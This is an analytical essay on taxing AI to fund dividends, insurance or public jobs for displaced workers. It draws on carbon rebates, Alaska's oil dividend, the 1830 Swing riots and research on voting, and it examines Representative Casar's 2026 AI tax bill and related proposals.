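A carbon tax makes fuel more expensive, and a rebate gives the money back. An AI tax that customers bear would work similarly if it paid for a dividend. In 2019, Canada's federal government introduced a carbon charge with a rebate in provinces without an adequate system of their own. The rebate depended on household size, not income or fuel use. About 80% of households got back more than they paid in carbon tax.

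The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues (2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first rebates. Many recipients didn't know they had received anything, and most were wrong about the amount:

| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they had received a rebate | 55% | 75% |
| Average guess at its size | C$149 | C$268 |
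| True average | C$217 | C$444 |
| Guessed within C$100 of their own rebate | 24% | 19% |
| Change in support for carbon pricing | Within 2 points | Up 5 points, to 32% |

At that time the rebate was a credit on one adult's tax return, which made it easy to miss. So Mildenberger and his colleagues showed half of a group of 605 people a copy of their tax return with the true rebate displayed prominently. These people raised their guesses, but their support for the tax did not change. They also became more likely to think they paid more than they got back, especially if they voted Conservative. They received no information about what the tax cost them, so they may have compared an accurate rebate with an exaggerated cost.

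From July 2022 Canada's federal government sent the carbon tax rebate as a separate payment four times a year. By 2024 a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax" anyway. In October 2023 the government weakened its own case by suspending the tax on heating oil, which mainly helped the Atlantic provinces. Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, cut the consumer carbon tax to zero from April 1, 2025, and the last rebates went out that month.

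Carney kept the carbon price on large industrial polluters, although it came with no household rebate. Canadians saw the consumer charge whenever they bought fuel, while the industrial one reached them only through the prices of other goods. The different outcomes suggest that a tax people rarely notice may last longer than a visible one that leaves most of them better off. High inflation also weakened support for the consumer charge, however, so its end doesn't prove that rebates can't work.

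Switzerland has had a carbon tax with a rebate since 2008. In 2019 each resident got 5.35 francs a month as a discount on health insurance. Only 12% of the people Mildenberger and his colleagues surveyed knew that the government returned revenue to the public, and 85% didn't know about the discount. Telling people about it modestly raised support for the existing tax, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for increasing the tax even slightly. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate. Two years later they approved a climate law that relied on subsidies and included no new tax.

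These rebates were meant to make people accept a tax. An AI dividend would have the harder task of making people accept the technology being taxed. One advantage is that if the tax fell mainly on AI companies' rents, most households would receive a payment and no matching bill.

### Alaska's oil dividend

In 1976 Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and other mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, which invests the money. Since 1982 nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a full year has received an equal yearly dividend. The amount has varied widely. It was $1,000 in 1982, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

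The dividend is popular. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half. He abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full payment.

It is harder to tell whether the dividend made Alaskans more favorable to oil production. They rejected higher oil taxes in 2014 and in 2020, by about 58% to 42% in the later vote. But the industry spent heavily on both campaigns, many Alaskans work in oil, and oil revenue lets the state do without an income tax. There is also no similar state without a dividend to compare with Alaska. And because the dividend comes from the fund's investments around the world, a fall in oil production would hardly affect the next payment.

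Jay Hammond, the governor who created the dividend, mainly wanted to give voters a reason to protect the fund from politicians. It worked, but the dividend now competes with public services for the same money. In 2019 Dunleavy vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including $130 million for the state university, while pressing for a dividend of about $3,000. After an outcry, he restored much of the university's money.

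Likewise, if an AI fund held shares in many industries, people might defend their dividend fiercely without caring whether AI development continued. If it held only AI shares, as Senator Sanders proposes, they would have more reason to want AI companies to do well, but their payments would be less secure. Alaska also differs from the other cases because oil production did not take away most Alaskans' work, so the dividend does not compensate anyone for a loss.

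### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of the winter income of farm laborers in England. Many lost this work to horse-powered machines that let one worker do the work of five. In August 1830, laborers in Kent began what became known as the Captain Swing riots, which spread across 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest.

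Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of those parishes and 13.6% of the others. The machines might not have caused this difference if, for example, farmers bought them where laborers were already restless, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less of on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but had been no more violent before the machines spread.

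By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. But the records miss many machines. Only 11% of the parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertisements for them. Each recorded machine probably represents several, so the effect of a single machine was probably much smaller.

Other work nearby seems to have softened the reaction. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where laborers could leave for factory jobs, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they couldn't apply the soil method to these smaller groups.

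The evidence on welfare is more mixed. England's tax-funded poor relief was more generous than relief on the Continent. In 1803 it came to about 9% of the income of the poorer half of households. Greif and Iyigun (2013), in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, compared English counties from the late seventeenth century onward and found that a large increase in relief (one standard deviation) went with about half as many food riots. The effect faded after 1800, and between 1816 and 1830 counties that spent more on relief had more riots.

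Greif and Iyigun partly blame population growth, which they think generous relief encouraged, and add that the authorities had stopped using relief to keep order. The poorest counties may also have both needed more relief and rioted more. Food riots differ from attacks on machines, so the study can't show how relief affected the Swing riots. At most, it shows that a welfare system that had helped keep the peace for a century did not prevent them.

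The army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences, few of which were carried out. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé nevertheless judged that the laborers had partly succeeded, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

Threshing machines took work from farm laborers, the largest group of workers in most English counties, without creating other work for them. AI has not done anything comparable so far. The laborers also could not vote, whereas a clerk today can vote for a party that promises to restrict AI.

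### Robots and votes for radical parties

Modern workers have mostly reacted to machines by voting. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, estimated how exposed individual Europeans were to robots. They predicted which jobs a similar person would have held before automation, because robots might already have pushed someone into a worse job. They then scored how easily machines could do the predicted jobs and combined this with the pace of robot adoption in the country. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration and the effects of globalization.

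In an earlier version of the study, Anelli and his co-authors found that people more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. This is a serious problem for an AI dividend, because the people who most need to believe a government's promise may trust that government least.

Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 election in areas with more robots. They calculated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if robot use had not grown in the years before. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have been decisive.

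These voters were not necessarily voting against robots. By April 2020 Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets, and trade or tariffs in at least 528. In Ladreit's experiment, people read an article about layoffs. When it gave no cause, those who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition were especially likely to favor tariffs and limits on immigration. This difference disappeared when the article attributed the layoffs to machines. Workers may therefore have blamed foreigners for some job losses that robots caused. That is less likely with AI, because politicians now attack it by name.

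It is unclear whether welfare reduces this reaction. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, combined 20 rounds of an international survey and found that compensation made little difference to how workers exposed to new technology voted. Where spending and job protection did have an effect, these workers voted for populists more often. Foster and Frieden found the opposite for voters in general. The two studies cover different policies and people, but Gingrich's workers are more like those AI might displace.

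Colantone is more optimistic about paying for compensation. He told Bocconi University that imports had ruined whole industrial districts, but that firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and earn money that governments could redistribute. AI may be similar, although the successful firms could be in another country.

### Visibility, timing and trust

Alaska's experience suggests that people will defend a payment they can see, while the Swiss case suggests that an unnoticed payment earns no gratitude. But Canada made its rebate more visible and still failed to win the public over. One difference is that Alaskans never had to weigh their dividend against a charge at the gas pump. Another is that Canadians had taken sides by party before the money arrived. Opinion on an AI dividend could also split by party, since support for Sanders's plan fell among Republicans when a poll mentioned his name.

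Foster and Frieden's results and Walker's defeat suggest that people punish cuts to money they have come to expect. A government that launched a large dividend while AI shares were expensive, then halved it after a crash, might have less support than if it had started with a small one.

Trust in a compensation program depends partly on who can stop the payments. Alaska's constitution protects the Permanent Fund's capital, but the state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature and governor decide each year's dividend. Workers could get trade adjustment aid only if an official accepted that trade had caused their layoff, and the program later depended on Congress renewing it. An equal payment to everyone doesn't require an official to decide why someone lost a job, but it gives a displaced clerk no more than anyone else.

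Money may also matter less to displaced workers than being able to find other work. The clearest sign of a softer reaction to machines comes from English parishes near factory towns, where laborers could earn a living elsewhere. If AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into, a dividend will have to make up for the loss of those jobs, which none of these payments had to do.

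## Choosing the trigger, the base and the use of the money

If displaced workers need new jobs more than they need checks, a government could tax AI and use the revenue to hire them. On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two fellow Democrats introduced a bill to do this. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would tax AI companies and create a Work Protection Administration within the Department of Labor, modeled on the New Deal agency that gave millions of Americans public jobs in the 1930s.

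Casar (2026) hopes the tax will do more than raise money. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, he calls slower AI adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers more time to adapt. He wants Americans to make choices about AI together, instead of leaving them to investors and executives. The bill therefore has to raise revenue, slow automation and win public acceptance, and a design that suits one of these aims can work against another.

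### Tokens, sales or data centers

Under the bill summarized in PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company that develops large AI models, modifies them or sells access to them would pay the larger of two amounts each year. The first is 2% of the market value of the tokens the company processes. The second is 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain deals with affiliated companies. Both rates would rise with unemployment.

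In an interview carried by TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Rep. Greg Casar explains that the second measure stops companies from lowering their tax by redefining the token. In practice, most companies would probably pay on sales. If a company sells $100 million of AI services and the tokens behind them are worth $100 million, it owes $3 million on the sales, because the token calculation gives only $2 million. A company would pay on tokens only if they were worth more than one and a half times its sales. That could happen at a search company that gives its AI answers away, but only if free tokens count. His *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens that companies sell, which would leave free ones out.

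A tax on sales suits a government that wants revenue, because developers owe it even when they make a loss. It is less useful for discouraging companies from replacing workers, because a hospital that uses AI to help its nurses pays the same rate as a bank that uses it to dismiss clerks.

In one case, the bill makes the tax depend on motive. A company that runs a model anyone can download owes the tax only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. This extends the tax to some AI that nobody sells, but it requires proof of motive, which employers have a strong incentive to withhold. A bank, for example, can say that its model helps existing staff serve more customers.

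Data centers are easier for a tax office to find. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon that would charge large data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, or less than $7 for each US adult. The money could pay for affordable housing, public lands and hazardous waste cleanup, and some of that spending might win over people who live near data centers. Senator Wyden's excise tax would apply to data center operators' gross receipts, and the revenue would help displaced workers. Neither tax would reach a firm that replaces its clerks with AI running in Ireland, and Leddy quotes Tax Foundation analysts who warn that ending US tax breaks for data centers could push the centers abroad.

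### A rate that follows unemployment

Casar's bill would begin taxing covered transactions a year after becoming law, whether or not AI had destroyed jobs by then, and higher unemployment would raise the rate. The bill uses the U-4 measure, which counts unemployed people plus those who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. The 2% and 3% rates apply while U-4 is 5% or less. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the headline unemployment rate, which was 4.3% in June 2026, so the threshold is close.

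A slow decline in hiring might never reach the trigger. Suppose AI keeps 300,000 graduates a year out of office jobs. If 200,000 of them work in shops or go back to college, they don't count as unemployed. In a labor force of about 170 million, the other 100,000 add about 0.06 percentage points to the unemployment rate. After five years, the increase would be about 0.3 points even if none of them found work. By then, 1.5 million people would have lost the careers they had planned, and the tax might still be at its starting rate. A clerk who moves to a job at half the pay doesn't affect U-4 either.

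Goldman Sachs researchers estimate that unemployment will rise by half a percentage point during the transition to AI, according to Transformer. That would take U-4 to roughly 5%, so the transition they expect would hardly raise the tax.

A recession would raise headline unemployment quickly, whatever its cause. In October 2009, after the financial crisis, the rate reached 10%. Casar's tax would have risen steeply, although AI had nothing to do with the crisis. Such an increase may still be partly justified. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. A firm that dismisses clerks because sales are falling may buy software instead of rehiring them when sales recover.

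Still, raising a tax in a recession takes money from businesses when they can least spare it. Total spending need not fall if the government spends the revenue on hiring straight away, but states and charities would first have to compete for the grants, which would delay the hiring. The Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. If it did so in a pandemic, the jobs program would lose its income just as unemployment peaked.

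The program could also undermine its own funding. Suppose U-4 is 5.3% and the Work Protection Administration funds jobs for 500,000 unemployed people. U-4 falls to about 5%, and the tax returns to its lowest rate while their salaries still depend on it. The bill makes this problem worse by giving priority to permanent jobs.

Other politicians would tie help for workers to the unemployment rate. Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*, reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was drafting a bill to start an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters in a row. A bill that Wyden announced in October would let unemployment benefits last up to 52 weeks, instead of the usual 26, once the rate reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

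A government worried mainly about revenue might watch labor's share of income instead. In a model that ITIF cites, tax revenue shrinks over a year only if this share drops from 57% to 52%. For revenue to shrink over ten years of steady decline, the share would have to fall to about 21%. If the model is right, a trigger based on lost revenue would rarely take effect, even while many clerks were losing their jobs.

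It seems better to keep the tax rate steady and let spending rise and fall with unemployment. A fund could save in good years and pay out in bad ones without raising taxes in a recession. A spending trigger based on unemployment would still miss young people who never get hired, at least until better data exist. Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to track AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours, and those figures could eventually support a better trigger.

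### How much money there would be

A 5% tax on Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would raise roughly $850 million a quarter, or $3.4 billion a year. Divided among 260 million US adults, that is about $13 each per year. This assumes that sales stay at that level, customers don't cut back, the tax also covers sales abroad and running the scheme costs nothing.

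Few people would notice a $13 payment, since many Canadians overlooked much larger carbon rebates. The table shows the yearly AI sales needed for a 5% tax to fund bigger payments.

| Yearly payment per adult | Revenue needed | AI sales needed | Compared with Anthropic's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | $3.4 billion | $68 billion | Equal |
| $100 | $26 billion | $520 billion | About 8 times |
| $500 | $130 billion | $2.6 trillion | About 38 times |
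| $1,000 | $260 billion | $5.2 trillion | About 76 times |

People would probably notice a $500 payment if it arrived separately, but it would require $2.6 trillion of taxed sales. A $1,000 payment would require $5.2 trillion, about a sixth of current US output. If taxed sales started at $200 billion and doubled every year, they would take five years to pass that amount. A government that wants a noticeable dividend sooner would have to tax something larger, such as capital income or consumption.

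The revenue would also pay for fewer jobs than Casar's comparison with the New Deal suggests. If taxed AI sales were $300 billion a year and each public job cost $70,000, including health coverage, a 3% tax would raise $9 billion, enough for about 129,000 jobs. If unemployment rose by one percentage point, 1.7 million more people would be out of work. Hiring all of them would cost $119 billion and require a tax of about 40%, even if AI sales didn't fall. Casar has said that the rate should change so that the program creates jobs as fast as AI eliminates them.

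Neither a 3% nor a 40% tax would slow AI adoption much. If AI prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the lower rate would delay a firm's purchase by about four days and the higher rate by 48 days. The lower rate is also unlikely to hold AI back given that Amodei, an AI company's chief executive, has himself suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, calling it a "reasonable solution to the problem", according to Osmonbekov.

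A tax that stopped firms from automating would raise nothing from those firms, like the $8,000 charge on the packing firm's machine. A government that uses the tax to pay for public jobs therefore needs firms to keep automating. When $2,000 of AI can replace a $50,000 clerk, the tax would have to exceed $48,000, or 2,400% of the AI's price, to stop the firm.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10% surcharge on AI use, partly to reduce the incentive to replace people. He notes that this roughly matches the 10% he says employers pay in payroll taxes. But the surcharge applies to a much smaller sum, $2,000 of AI instead of a $50,000 salary.

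### Paying displaced workers or paying everyone

The $3.4 billion could give every adult $13, or it could give 136,000 displaced workers $25,000 each. Paying $25,000 to every adult would cost $6.5 trillion, close to what the federal government spends in a year. So as long as an AI tax raises only a few billion dollars, it can adequately support only a limited number of people.

Workers displaced by AI are hard to identify. Americans left jobs about 63 million times in 2025, including quits and retirements (Fortune, 2026). Suppose 20 million people who lost jobs apply for aid, and AI caused 400,000 of those losses. If officials judge 95% of cases in each group correctly, they approve 380,000 people who qualify and refuse 20,000. They also approve 980,000 people who lost their jobs for other reasons, so about 72% of the payments go to people the program wasn't meant to help. Stricter tests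 would reduce these mistaken approvals but exclude more people whom AI did displace.

Most of those 980,000 would need the money too. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes stronger support for people who lose a job "for any reason", which removes the need to prove that AI was responsible. Wyden's bill mostly does the same, setting minimum standards for unemployment benefits and creating an allowance for jobseekers whom the system now misses, including gig workers. But its Transition Wages program, which would support people while they retrain, is for workers displaced by AI, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), so somebody would again have to decide who qualifies. The Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* draws lessons from the failures of trade adjustment aid, including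 that help should arrive quickly and leave workers room to choose. Both are harder to achieve if somebody must investigate why each job disappeared.

The economist Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026) offers another form of targeted help. It details and costs a strategy to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. An insurance scheme generally sets the benefit first and then has to be funded, while the size of a dividend depends on how much the tax raises.

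If an insurance plan replaced half of a worker's lost pay for two years, a clerk who went from a $50,000 job to a $30,000 one would get $10,000 a year. If 400,000 people like her joined each year, the plan would support 800,000 at a time and cost $8 billion a year. A 5% tax on $160 billion of AI sales would raise that amount, which would come to about $31 each year per adult if it were divided equally among all adults instead.

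Everyone who gets an equal payment has a reason to defend the program. Insurance does far more for the clerk, but most people would never receive a payment from it. It might still ease their fears about AI if they knew about it and trusted it to pay. A $13 or $31 dividend would win over hardly anyone, so until AI tax revenue is many times larger, insurance looks like the better use of the money, even for a government mainly interested in public acceptance.

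Public jobs are more visible, since parents see a new childcare center whether or not they work there. Casar's bill would fund jobs in 17 areas, including health, housing, conservation and local news. Workers would have to do the main duties themselves for at least 30 hours a week, and would get health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A graduate no firm had hired could take one of these jobs without showing that AI was to blame. But the bill requires only that pay meet the applicable minimums, so a displaced translator might be offered care work at much less than she used to earn.

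Casar told the New York Times that he finds a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute. But a job program helps only people who can do the jobs. An older clerk with a bad back, for example, may need a basic income more than a construction job.

### Keeping the money for its purpose

All the revenue from Casar's tax would go into a trust fund, and up to 20% of the fund's money each year could pay for training. Weinberg would go further by starting to collect now, reserving the money by law for displaced workers and deciding later how to spend it, since nobody yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest. Until then, though, voters would see the money accumulate without benefiting from it.

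A federal trust fund is also weaker protection than it sounds. Such funds usually hold Treasury bonds, so the government borrows the cash, spends it on other things and has to find the money again when workers need it. A fund that owned shares or other private assets wouldn't have this problem, though it could lose money in a crash. A later Congress can also change the law, whatever the fund holds. Gordon and Patel warn that interest on the national debt is taking up a growing share of the budget, so a large unspent fund would tempt Congress.

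States can also use the money for other purposes without breaking the rules. Suppose a state employs 1,000 childcare workers and gets a federal grant to hire 200 more. If it hires them but lets 200 of its own positions lapse, it still employs 1,000, and the AI tax has in effect paid for something else in the state budget. The federal government could require states to keep up their own spending, but it would have to guess how much they would have spent without the grant.

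The wider a fund's purposes, the harder it is to tell whether anyone has diverted the money. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund in September 2025. It would spend contributions from leading AI companies on workforce development, energy and technology infrastructure, and the responsible use of AI, according to Akin's *Sen. Kelly Unveils “AI for America” Plan* (2025). A new power line might keep household bills down, or it might mainly serve the next data center. Muresianu points out that the plan didn't specify a tax, though it suggested taxing the industry's profits or revenues. A year later, Kelly announced a bill for a dedicated trust fund to support workers, jobseekers and communities (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

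Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) is narrower. It would create a temporary fund, tied to AI infrastructure instead of AI use, to pay for labor market data and training. Some trainees would have to pay a third of the cost when they enrolled and another third if they dropped out, perhaps because they had found a job.

The best protection may be a promise specific enough for people to notice when a government breaks it. A clerk who knows she is entitled to $10,000 a year for two years will complain if she gets $7,000, but hardly anyone would notice a smaller grant to a state training board. A specific promise is harder to adapt, though. If AI mostly kept young people from getting a first job, an insurance plan based on lost wages would pay them nothing, and the people already receiving benefits would resist redirecting the money.
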